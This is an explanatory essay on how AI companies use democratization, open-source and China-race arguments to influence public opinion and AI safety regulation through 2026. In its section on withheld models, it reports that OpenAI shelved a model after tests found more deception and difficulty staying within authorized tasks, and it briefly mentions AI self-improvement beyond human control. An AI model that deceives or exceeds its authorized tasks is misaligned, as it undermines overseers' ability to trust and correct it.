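# How AI developers use messaging to shape public opinion and the prospects of AI safety regulation

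## What framing is and how it could change policy

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, also take part in the debate over how governments should regulate them. They, their investors and their trade associations publish essays and policy papers, testify before legislatures, hire lobbyists and pay for advertising. Much of this messaging defends fast release and light regulation with three recurring arguments. The democratization argument is that wide access to AI spreads power, so limits on release are undemocratic. The open-source argument is that developers should let anyone download their models. The race argument is that a country, usually the United States, must stay ahead of China in AI and that regulation would make it lose its lead. Other campaigns, some with funding from Anthropic, push for stronger rules.

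Developers usually use "open source" to mean an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers it acquires in training) are available to download. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The label is loose because a company can publish the weights and still withhold the training data and code.

Safety regulation here means laws that require developers of advanced AI to test their models, disclose information about them, report incidents or accept liability. The US Congress has passed no general law of this kind, while California and New York have, so much of the American dispute concerns preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can override state laws because the Constitution ranks federal statutes above state ones. A president acting alone can direct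 agencies to sue a state or withhold grants from it, but cannot void its statute.

### The dispute from 2017 to December 2026

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American advocates of the race argument have cited it ever since. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. In 2022 Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, and OpenAI's ChatGPT became available to the public. In July and September 2023, fifteen companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). That October President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. The European Union's AI Act,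 which entered into force in August 2024, set binding rules, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) drew a contrast between the two approaches. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in September 2024. On January 20, 2025, Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but by November Republicans were circulating new language to preempt them (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), and in December Trump signed an order aimed at those laws. In June 2026 he signed another order, which set up a voluntary government review of new models. Two days later, Roll Call reported on a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would preempt state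 laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By September Senate negotiators had a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), but the talks stalled that month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post of Senate majority leader, then published an AI plan with mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, 2026). On December 4 the Associated Press reported on the party's plans for AI beyond the chipmaker Nvidia (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing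 AI's worst harms*, 2026).

### Frames and framing effects

Researchers still use the definition of framing that the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in *Framing* (1993). He defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable in a message, in a way that favors a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves praise or blame, and what to do about it. A message may cover only some of these points, and a single sentence can cover several.

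For example, in April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit flaws in software, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Here are two invented ways of describing that decision.

| | Safety frame | Democratization frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Attackers could use the model to break into hospitals and power grids | Most firms cannot use the best tool for finding holes in their own software |
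| Cause | Capabilities have outrun safeguards | One company decides who gets access |
| Judgment | Holding the model back was responsible | Private gatekeeping is unfair |
| Remedy | Require tests before any release | Open the model to everyone |

Both columns could be accurate about the release, but the safety version leaves out the defenders who go without the tool, and the democratization version leaves out the attackers. Entman thought such omissions could guide an audience as much as what a writer includes.

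A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by which considerations a message stresses. To measure one, a researcher randomly assigns people to read either a safety version or a democratization version of a message, then asks everyone the same question, such as whether government should require tests before release. If 65 percent of those who read the safety version say yes and 50 percent of those who read the democratization version do, the framing effect is 15 percentage points. To find out which version changed opinion, the researcher needs a third group that reads only the bare facts. Random assignment matters because people ordinarily choose what they read. If a poll finds that readers of pro-industry newsletters oppose regulation, the newsletters may have changed their views, or people who already opposed regulation may have been more likely to subscribe.

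Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the certain option would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when told that 400 would die, though the outcome is the same. The arguments about AI differ because security and access are separate, real considerations, and a person who gives more weight to one after hearing about it has not necessarily made a mistake. A closer parallel in Entman's article is a survey finding on AIDS, in which a majority backed the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

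Entman also separated four places where frames occur: the communicator's mind, the text, the receiver's thinking, and the culture, meaning the stock of frames that most people in a society share. He cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. A thousand company posts about China are good evidence of what companies chose to stress, but not yet of how readers interpreted it. Much depends on what readers already believe, and the race argument may have an advantage because it closely resembles the cold war frame, Entman's example of a dominant frame. In that frame, American news treated a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as its source and recommended American support for the other side. The race argument puts China in place of the rebels and faster AI development in place of military aid.

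### What a message might change

An acceptability norm is a widely shared sense of which AI releases and uses are tolerable without further safeguards. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months as a precaution. By 2023 Meta was offering the weights of Llama 2, a far stronger model, for download. The norm had loosened, but messaging may not be the reason. GPT-2 did little visible harm after its release, and people may have learned from that.

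Elite opinion means the views of lawmakers, their staff, officials, advisers and journalists. These people largely determine which policy options are seriously considered. Before the 1991 Gulf War, in Entman's account, American elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so news coverage presented a choice between war soon and sanctions with war probably later. Critics outside that range got little coverage and won few supporters, so elites felt no pressure to widen it. The range can also widen. In a letter dated November 19, 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for majority leader to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance themselves without human control (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He listed the ban alongside third-party evaluations and the promotion of open-source innovation,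 a combination that fits neither column of the table above.

Political feasibility is how likely a proposed rule is to be introduced, passed, signed and kept in force, given who supports and opposes it. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they have to infer it from evidence of uneven quality. Introduced bills are the easiest to count but the least informative, because a single member can file a bill that has no chance of passing. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, found dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September 2026, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Vote margins are more informative, though party leaders tend not to hold votes they expect to lose. A veto shows that a bill had majority support in the legislature but not the executive's support. If one government passes a law and another overrides it,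 the rule was feasible only in the first.

Weakened provisions may be the most telling trace, since they show where opponents pressed and how far they got. Trump had planned to sign an AI order in May 2026. The version he signed in June cut the period for voluntary government review of a new model from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quotes Politico calling this "the AI industry’s latest victory". But comparing two drafts reveals a concession, not its cause. Some infeasible rules also leave no trace, because legislators who expect them to fail never draft them.

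### From message to law

The long route from a message to a law goes through voters. People have to encounter the message, and some have to change their opinion. The issue then needs salience, which is how much attention voters give it and how much it affects their vote. Finally, legislators have to see a threat to their seats, or a reward, and vote differently because of it.

A campaign's effect shrinks at each step between reaching voters and changing their votes. Suppose a campaign reaches 40 percent of a state's voters and changes the minds of one in twenty of them. Opinion in the state moves by two points (0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02). If one convert in ten cares enough to choose a candidate on the issue, the campaign has shifted 0.2 percent of the electorate, which matters only in a very close race. A campaign can do better by working on salience alone, raising the importance of AI among people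 who already agree with it. A campaign whose position is unpopular can do the opposite and talk about something else.

Legislators respond to what they think voters will do, so the threat of election spending can influence them even if no votes change. A super PAC can be used to make such a threat. It is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. A dark-money group is a nonprofit that can pay for political messages without naming its donors. When such a group gives to a super PAC, the public report may list only the nonprofit, leaving the original source hidden.

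The 2026 midterms show how hard the salience step is to measure. More than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to exit polls cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). But the question combined the two issues, so a voter angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills counts the same as one worried about untested models. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives data centers the larger role. Hickenlooper still drew an electoral lesson, describing the time before the presidential election as a "two-year audition" and making AI safety one of three priorities on which Democrats should perform.

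Company executives and lobbyists also take their arguments directly to officials, without going through voters, in meetings, draft amendments and private briefings. Some of this appears in lobbying disclosures, the reports that US lobbyists must file on their clients, spending and subjects. A disclosure can show that a company lobbied the Senate on a given AI bill and roughly what it spent, but not which senators its lobbyists met or what they said.

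Some of these meetings include many companies. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors, a decision that Hickok and Rotenberg opposed at the time and still call a mistake. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, the most advanced ones. The administration does not plan to publish the framework (Fortune, 2026), so voters could hardly have an opinion on its terms.

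Arguments that companies favor appear in officials' speech. When Trump postponed the AI order in May 2026, he made the race argument, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. The order he signed in June creates no mandatory licensing or advance approval for new models, which is what advocates of that argument wanted. But Trump may have held the view before any company put it to him, or he may have had several reasons and given the most presentable one.

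### Three accounts of the influence

The simplest account is that messages persuade the public, and lawmakers follow the public. If so, people randomly exposed to the race or democratization argument should become less favorable to safety regulation, and the change should last longer than the survey. Opinion should shift more where campaigns spend more, and it should shift before lawmakers do. Rising attention should help a developer whose arguments are winning. Business has won this way before. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, describes a Swiss inheritance tax initiative that business associations presented as a killer of small and medium-sized firms. The press took up that description, which helped turn voters against the tax. However, the associations were united, and the proposal went to a popular vote, so public opinion decided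 the outcome directly.

Culpepper is better known for a different account, which he calls quiet politics. Culpepper (2011), *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, covers the rules on corporate control, including takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, where organized managers usually got the rules they wanted. He attributed their influence to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, and explicitly not to campaign donations. Voters did care about executive pay, and its politics were less quiet. In Culpepper (2012), *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the book's closing chapter, he writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

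Applied to AI, quiet politics means that the messages influence officials while the public pays little attention. They may change an official's mind, or they may supply a respectable public reason for a vote the official already meant to cast. Polls could then stay flat, or even favor strict rules, while committees weaken bills. The arguments should show up more in what lawmakers and their staff say than in what voters say. Technical provisions that few people follow, such as the length of a review period, should be the easiest to weaken. The influence should fade once AI becomes a voting issue, which makes the months after the 2026 midterms a useful test.

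Older research supports that last expectation. According to an article in American Affairs, Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a large general business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Culpepper's later work adds two conditions that fit AI closely. Quiet influence depends on deference to expertise, which AI developers have had plenty of because few legislators can judge a model for themselves. It also weakens where firms disagree, and Anthropic and its competitors have often been on opposite sides over safety rules.

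The remaining account is that messages accompany money and interests and add little to their influence. Lawmakers side with developers because of donations, party, jobs in the district or the wish to keep investment at home, and the arguments only justify decisions made for those reasons. Culpepper calls the investment part structural power, the influence a firm has because a government depends on it, whether or not anyone lobbies. In Ireland, governments of different parties all had to consider the demands of Silicon Valley firms because the country's growth depended on them. Developers who make the race argument come close to claiming structural power openly, citing national security as well as jobs.

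If money and interests determine AI policy and framing has little effect, then knowing which arguments a lawmaker heard should add almost nothing to a prediction of the lawmaker's position based on party, donors and local industries. Companies should be able to swap one argument for another and get the same result. Lawmakers who repeat the race argument should turn out to have opposed regulation before they started using that argument. The election results count against the crudest version of this view, in which money buys seats, because most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November 2026 lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These losses are not evidence against the version in which officials fear losing investment, and a member who won may still remember who paid for the advertising.

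These accounts can all be partly true, for different rules or at different stages of the same bill. They are hard to tell apart mainly because the companies that spend the most on lobbying also tend to publish the most, hold the most meetings and employ the most people. An experiment can separate the effect of a message from the effect of the money behind it, but only for the ordinary people who take part. Quiet politics concerns officials, who rarely take part in experiments.

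## Company statements on democratizing AI and open-source release

Companies were promising to democratize AI years before ChatGPT. By March 2017, cloud computing companies were using the word so often that it became the subject of a news story, *Google Joins Chorus of Cloud Companies Promising to Democratize AI* (Petersen, 2017). Most readers take "democratize" to suggest a change in who holds power, but companies more often use it to mean that a product has become easier to get.

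Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, sorted statements by AI companies into four meanings:

- Democratizing use means making AI tools cheaper and easier for ordinary people to use.
- Democratizing development means helping more people build or adapt AI systems, for example by sharing models, lending computing power or offering tools that need no programming.
- Democratizing profits means spreading the money that AI companies make, through taxes, donations or binding pledges.
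- Democratizing governance means giving the people affected a say in how companies build, release and use AI, and in where the profits go.

Sharing governance can conflict with other forms of AI democratization, because people who get a say may choose to restrict access. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug discovery software. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and someone could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. A public that understood this might prefer to license a few users and share the resulting medicines.

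They conclude that governance takes precedence, because sharing use or development is valuable only if the people affected want it. Where those people prefer restrictions, restricting access is the democratic choice. A company that just means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". A defender of wide access can reply that some freedoms should not depend on majority approval, and can point out that the authorities who once licensed printing presses mostly wanted to control what people read. That reply is stronger for tools that mainly affect the person using them than for a model that could help one user harm many others, which is the kind of model that safety regulation is about.

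### What companies offered to share

Microsoft's *Democratizing AI* (September 2016) also invoked the printing press, calling it the first democratizing event in access to information and presenting AI as a successor. Microsoft planned to "infuse every application" with intelligence, open the same capabilities to outside developers and rent out an AI supercomputer through its cloud. This would democratize the use of AI, and to some extent its development, but only through Microsoft products. The printing press comparison would fit a downloadable model better, since printers owned their presses. In November 2016, *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* called democratization an ambition Microsoft shared with OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group.

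Google's messaging on democratizing AI leaned toward helping more people develop it. In *Cloud AutoML* (January 2018), Google's cloud managers described a "mission to democratize AI" and offered a service that let businesses with little expertise build image-recognition models by uploading pictures. Disney and Urban Outfitters, both early customers, trained and ran models for their own catalogs on Google's cloud.

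Meta used the word "democratizing" for a model that most people could not get. In May, its *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The license barred commercial use, and Meta granted access only to researchers and organizations that applied. According to Meta, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model by late July, and 668 entities had received it. Meta still shared more than its competitors did, including the training code and a logbook of problems during training. It limited access "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", a reason that is hard to reconcile with its later case for letting anyone download a model.

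Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, framed its claims in the most political terms. Its motto was "AI by the people, for the people". Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, said only the Vietnamese knew what was best for them and warned against leaving the technology to "a centralised, unelected entity", though Stability was also unelected. Seger and colleagues observe that he was defending Stability's decision to publish its model and did not address who should make such decisions.

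Companies have said less about sharing profits. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in 2021 that it would be a failure if a handful of West Coast companies captured most of the value from AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted the benefits, ideally, to reach all of humanity. In the remarks Seger and colleagues quote, neither executive explains how to achieve this. OpenAI did have a mechanism for sharing profits, a cap on what its shareholders could earn, but dropped it when the company restructured in October 2025.

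On governance, Meta has convened groups of users to deliberate on policy questions, and Anthropic asked members of the public to help write principles for a model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes these as promising first steps toward democratic control. Both exercises concerned how a product should behave, and neither gave the public a vote on its release.

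Academic researchers are hardly more exact than companies about what "democratization" means. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) covers computer science papers with democratization as a theme. Of these, 75 percent did not state what goal democratization served, and 59 percent did not explain how it would come about. When researchers named a goal, it was mainly access. Companies therefore may not have been distorting an established meaning, since technical people were already using the word loosely.

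### From wide use to shared control at OpenAI

OpenAI has tied its release decisions to democratization more closely than any other developer. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, that it wanted the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" to be widely shared. It defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems generally smarter than humans. Most of the essay defends gradual release, which the company now calls iterative deployment.

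According to this argument, regularly releasing AI systems is itself a safety measure. The reasoning starts from the claim that nobody can plan for AGI in the abstract, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. If a developer releases a series of weaker systems, people see the benefits and harms while the stakes are low, lawmakers have time to write rules, and the developer learns how people misuse its products. A developer that holds everything back and then releases something very powerful has only one chance to get it right.

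The argument works best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the company can watch for abuse and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes weights can do neither, yet OpenAI listed open-sourcing beside hosted access as a way to promote use. The argument also assumes that society can adapt before the next system arrives, but developers decide when that happens. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits, but OpenAI itself would make that judgment. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI's essay to an imagined ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

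In 2023, though, OpenAI used gradual release to argue for some safety rules. The same essay supported independent audits before release, public standards for when to stop a training run, and government insight into the largest runs.

OpenAI predicted that "democratized access" would lead to better research, more benefits and "decentralized power". Access does give people some useful power in dealing with other people and institutions. In an example adapted from Seger and colleagues, someone with little education can use ChatGPT to write a formal complaint to a landlord. But access gives users no control over OpenAI, which still decides what to train, what to charge and which requests to refuse.

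OpenAI next used the word "democratic" to contrast democracies with authoritarian states, after earlier using it to contrast companies with the public. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a program offering governments help with data centers and a localized ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). Partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project. The company defined "democratic AI" as AI that protects long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, a free market, and preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". The examples did not include elections or public oversight of developers.

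In a companion paper on security, OpenAI put "Extend and maintain our technology leadership" first among the program's principles. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described global expansion as one key to making the company's huge investments pay off. Hendrix (2025), writing in Tech Policy Press, asked whether partnering closely with the US government was a good way to advance democratic AI while democracy at home was faltering.

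Democratization then became the first of OpenAI's five principles. In *Our principles*, published on April 26, Altman (2026) wrote that either a handful of companies would hold the power of superintelligence or people would hold it in a decentralized way. OpenAI's goal was to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible." The Decoder, a news site, noted that Altman left out a third possibility, a market of many competing providers. Leaving it out lets OpenAI describe itself as decentralizing power even if it serves most of the world's users from its own data centers.

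Altman went beyond access, writing that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should settle the key decisions about AI. He did not name any such process or any decision that OpenAI would hand over. OpenAI (2026) opened its June policy agenda with the same principles, keeping the sentence about resisting concentrated power but leaving out the one about democratic processes. On profits, Altman suggested that governments might need new economic models.

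OpenAI has also changed its account of GPT-2, the model it held back in 2019. By 2025 it was calling that decision "outsized caution", according to The Decoder. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputed this, arguing that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. In 2026 Altman called the concern a "misplaced worry". If Brundage is right, the company now presents a successful precaution as needless fear. The newer account would be more useful to anyone who wants to loosen the norm about what developers may release.

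### The case for open-source release

Open-source release democratizes AI development further than a cloud service can, because people receive the model itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), published with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters.

On competition, he compared AI to operating systems, where the open-source Linux displaced closed versions of Unix. Developers could adapt Llama to their needs, keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a vendor that might raise prices or change its terms. On control, he argued that open release keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. On security, he held that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its flaws. Deliberate misuse worried him more, but he thought the right comparison was with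 what people could already find through a search engine. If everyone had models of the same generation, large institutions with more computing power could hold off attackers with less. (He added that closing American models would not keep them from China.)

Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that releasing models openly served Meta's interest. Apple had long controlled what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want another company to have similar control over Meta's work with AI. Meta could afford to give models away because selling access to them was not its business.

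In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, contrasted start-ups, or "Little Tech," with the established giants and called bad government policy the greatest threat to Little Tech. The argument is that large companies can absorb compliance costs that start-ups cannot, so rules written to restrain big developers end up protecting them. Open models matter here because a start-up can build on one without training its own. Andreessen had already written, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), that there should be "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever." He sat on Meta's board, and his firm led a large investment in the French start-up Mistral in December 2023. In November 2024 both founders signed a joint policy statement with the leaders of Microsoft, one of the largest technology companies.

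Mistral made a European version of the case for open release. When it released its first model in September 2023, under a license that allows almost any use, it promised a credible alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly and called community-backed development the surest way to fight censorship and bias. Because the oligopoly was American, this was also an argument about sovereignty, since a European bank or ministry could run Mistral's model on its own machines. In February 2024, however, Mistral launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, without open weights and with Microsoft as its distribution partner. It has mixed open and closed releases since. When *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) surveyed the field in October, Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 but not yet released its weights.

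### The objection that open models leave power where it was

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker challenged the claim about power in *Open (For Business)* (2023) and developed their argument in a 2024 *Nature* article. They listed what an AI system requires (data, labor, software frameworks, computing power and the model itself) and asked which parts "open" releases include. These releases usually include only the model, and without the training data outsiders cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Few organizations could afford the computing power even if they had the data. Meta and Google created the most popular frameworks, and they benefit when outside developers learn to build the way they do.

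The paper acknowledges that openness has benefits, since outsiders can examine, reuse and extend an open model. But it finds that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in the industry, and that talk of openness often helps large companies keep their power, for instance by presenting them as allies of small developers whenever regulation comes up.

Start-ups' dependence on large technology companies is a serious problem for the little-tech argument. A start-up that downloads Llama avoids paying OpenAI, but most start-ups rent computers from Microsoft, Amazon or Google to run it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes research finding that "with vanishingly few exceptions" start-ups and AI labs depend on those firms for computing power and customers. She also quotes Whittaker on a federal commission, chaired by former Google chief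 executive Eric Schmidt, that recommended public funding for AI research infrastructure in the name of "democratizing" access.

Open weights did give users more bargaining power, because they can switch providers or run a model themselves, and the critics' evidence is weaker on this narrower point. Zuckerberg claimed that running Llama 3.1 cost about half as much as using a comparable closed model. Lower prices and easier switching benefit users, but they fall well short of what "democratize" suggests.

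### Marginal risk and the Commerce Department's decision

Defenders of open models answer the safety objection with marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a method for assessing it. An analyst identifies a specific threat, describes how serious it is without open models, and lists the existing defenses. The analyst then assesses how much risk an open model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against, stating any assumptions. For example, a chatbot's advice on making a pathogen may be alarming, but its marginal risk is close to zero if a library book contains the same advice.

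The team applied this to earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had not measured how much risk open models added. In two case studies of their own, they judged that the marginal risk was low at the time for automatically finding software vulnerabilities, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

Marginal risk is a better standard than a list of frightening outputs, but it has weaknesses. A missing study is not evidence of safety. The baseline rises with every release, so many small additions, each acceptable compared with the last, can add up to a large one. The model people end up using may also be stronger than the one the developer assessed. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared official open-weight releases with versions that outside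 developers had trained further. They found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals in every size class, with the largest advantage among small models. Defenders of openness can use the same result to argue that sharing models speeds up progress.

The US government adopted the marginal approach. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights, and the department's telecommunications agency reported in July 2024. The agency considered restricting, promoting or monitoring such models, and chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions at that point nor showed that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, assess it against set thresholds and be ready to act, possibly by limiting access to some weights.

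Open-source advocates treated this as a victory because the federal government had considered limits and declined to impose them. The agency had accepted their method but not Andreessen's conclusion that there should be no barriers. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan came much closer to the advocates' position by encouraging open models.

### Three releases

Stability published Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It could run on an ordinary gaming computer, and users could switch off its filter for sexual images. The release brought the benefits Mostaque had promised, as hobbyists and small companies quickly built on it. It also made other developers' caution less effective. Google researchers had described a technique for copying a particular subject or style from a few pictures, but withheld the code because of possible misuse. Seger and colleagues report that one person reproduced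 the technique on Stable Diffusion in 11 days and published the result. Openly available image models have the clearest record of harm from open release. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using them to make child sexual abuse material.

In February 2023 Meta limited the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, as it had with OPT-175B, and about a week later somebody leaked them. That July it offered Llama 2 for download to nearly everyone. The leak did no obvious damage on the scale critics feared, and Meta could reasonably conclude that its restriction had achieved little. Meta still withheld Llama 2's training data, and its open license required a separate agreement from any company with more than 700 million monthly users, which in practice meant Meta's largest competitors. Llama does not meet the definition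 of open-source AI published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The AI definition calls for detailed information about training data.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The company presented them as a contribution to democratic AI, and it did more than Stability or Meta to measure marginal risk before release. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, assuming that a determined attacker would do the same. The modified model was still less capable in these areas than OpenAI's closed model o3. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but the researchers did not consider this a substantial advance. They wrote that these findings contributed to the decision to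 release. The test directly addressed the worry that others would modify the model after release, but only for methods OpenAI knew in 2025. OpenAI both ran the test and decided what result was good enough.

### When companies began withholding models

The 2024 judgment about software vulnerabilities no longer held by 2026. In April of that year, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which would use it to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), an outside review by Epoch AI, found a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, and a less certain gain in finding them. Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model, so it broke no promise. But it chose the recipients without any public process, which is the gatekeeping that Zuckerberg and Mostaque had warned about.

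The restriction on general access was short. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This resembles the staged release that OpenAI recommended in 2023, and a company can do it only with a model it hosts.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The tests found more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Altman had allowed for such a decision in April, when he wrote that the company might have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". In June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* to propose an international organization that could help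 the world slow frontier development when necessary.

The argument for democratizing AI applies better to Mythos than to Astra because the two models were held back for different reasons. The danger with Mythos was what some users might do with it, so a critic could answer that defenders outnumber attackers and should have the tool. The danger with Astra was partly what the model might do regardless of its user's wishes, and giving an unreliable system to more people does not give them more power over it. OpenAI continued to talk about access, and in November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

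Zuckerberg responded to the new climate with a 6,500-word essay on August 10, 2026, the day Meta released a new open model (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He warned that superintelligence in the hands of a few people, companies or governments, or of "AI itself", would leave everyone else worse off (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*). He argued that restricting open source would be a mistake. He also offered a form of shared control, in which Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases (Axios, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). This would limit Meta's executives but give no vote to the people affected. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Fortune that Meta's path led to human replacement and disempowerment, and called for governments to arrange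 a pause.

### Are Meta's 2026 models open?

In July 2025, a year after his open-source essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. He gave safety as the reason. Over the same period, Meta set out to build proprietary models that it could charge for, according to a news column in Jewish World Review. In 2024 he had said Meta could release its models openly because it did not sell access to them. That reason no longer applied once Meta began selling access, and it is hard to tell from the outside how much safety influenced the change.

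| Meta model | Announced in 2026 | Can the public download the weights? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | August | Yes | Permissive license; small enough for a personal computer |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Not at release | Meta would not say whether it would open them |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October | No | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Yes | Custom license with several restrictions |

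The Muse Spark 1.3 entry comes from *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), and the October entries come from Lambert. Meta opened its smaller and older technology and kept its strongest models closed. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training.

The open models are only partly open. Muse Glimmer's users do not get everything that went into making it. Muse Spark Open's license requires companies to display "Built with Muse", requires a separate agreement from any that earn more than $20 million a month, and forbids certain uses. Lambert considers the model "extremely not open-source" because of these terms, but he still calls it the strongest American open model by quite some margin and expects many people to build on it and ignore the license.

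The model's marginal risk is probably small, at least measured by capability. Lambert ranks it behind two Chinese models that were already available, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. But he also finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar performance, so a release that adds no new capability may still lead more people to use existing capabilities.

One term in Meta's license for Muse Spark Open conflicts with Zuckerberg's August essay. He had defended distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later, the license extended its restrictions to Muse Spark Open's outputs, and Lambert could not say whether a developer may safely train on them.

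## Company statements on the race with China

Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay also relied on the race argument. He wrote that American developers face barriers that put them at a disadvantage to Chinese rivals, including in training data, and that policy should lower those barriers (Fortune, 2026). He had been making versions of this argument for eight years.

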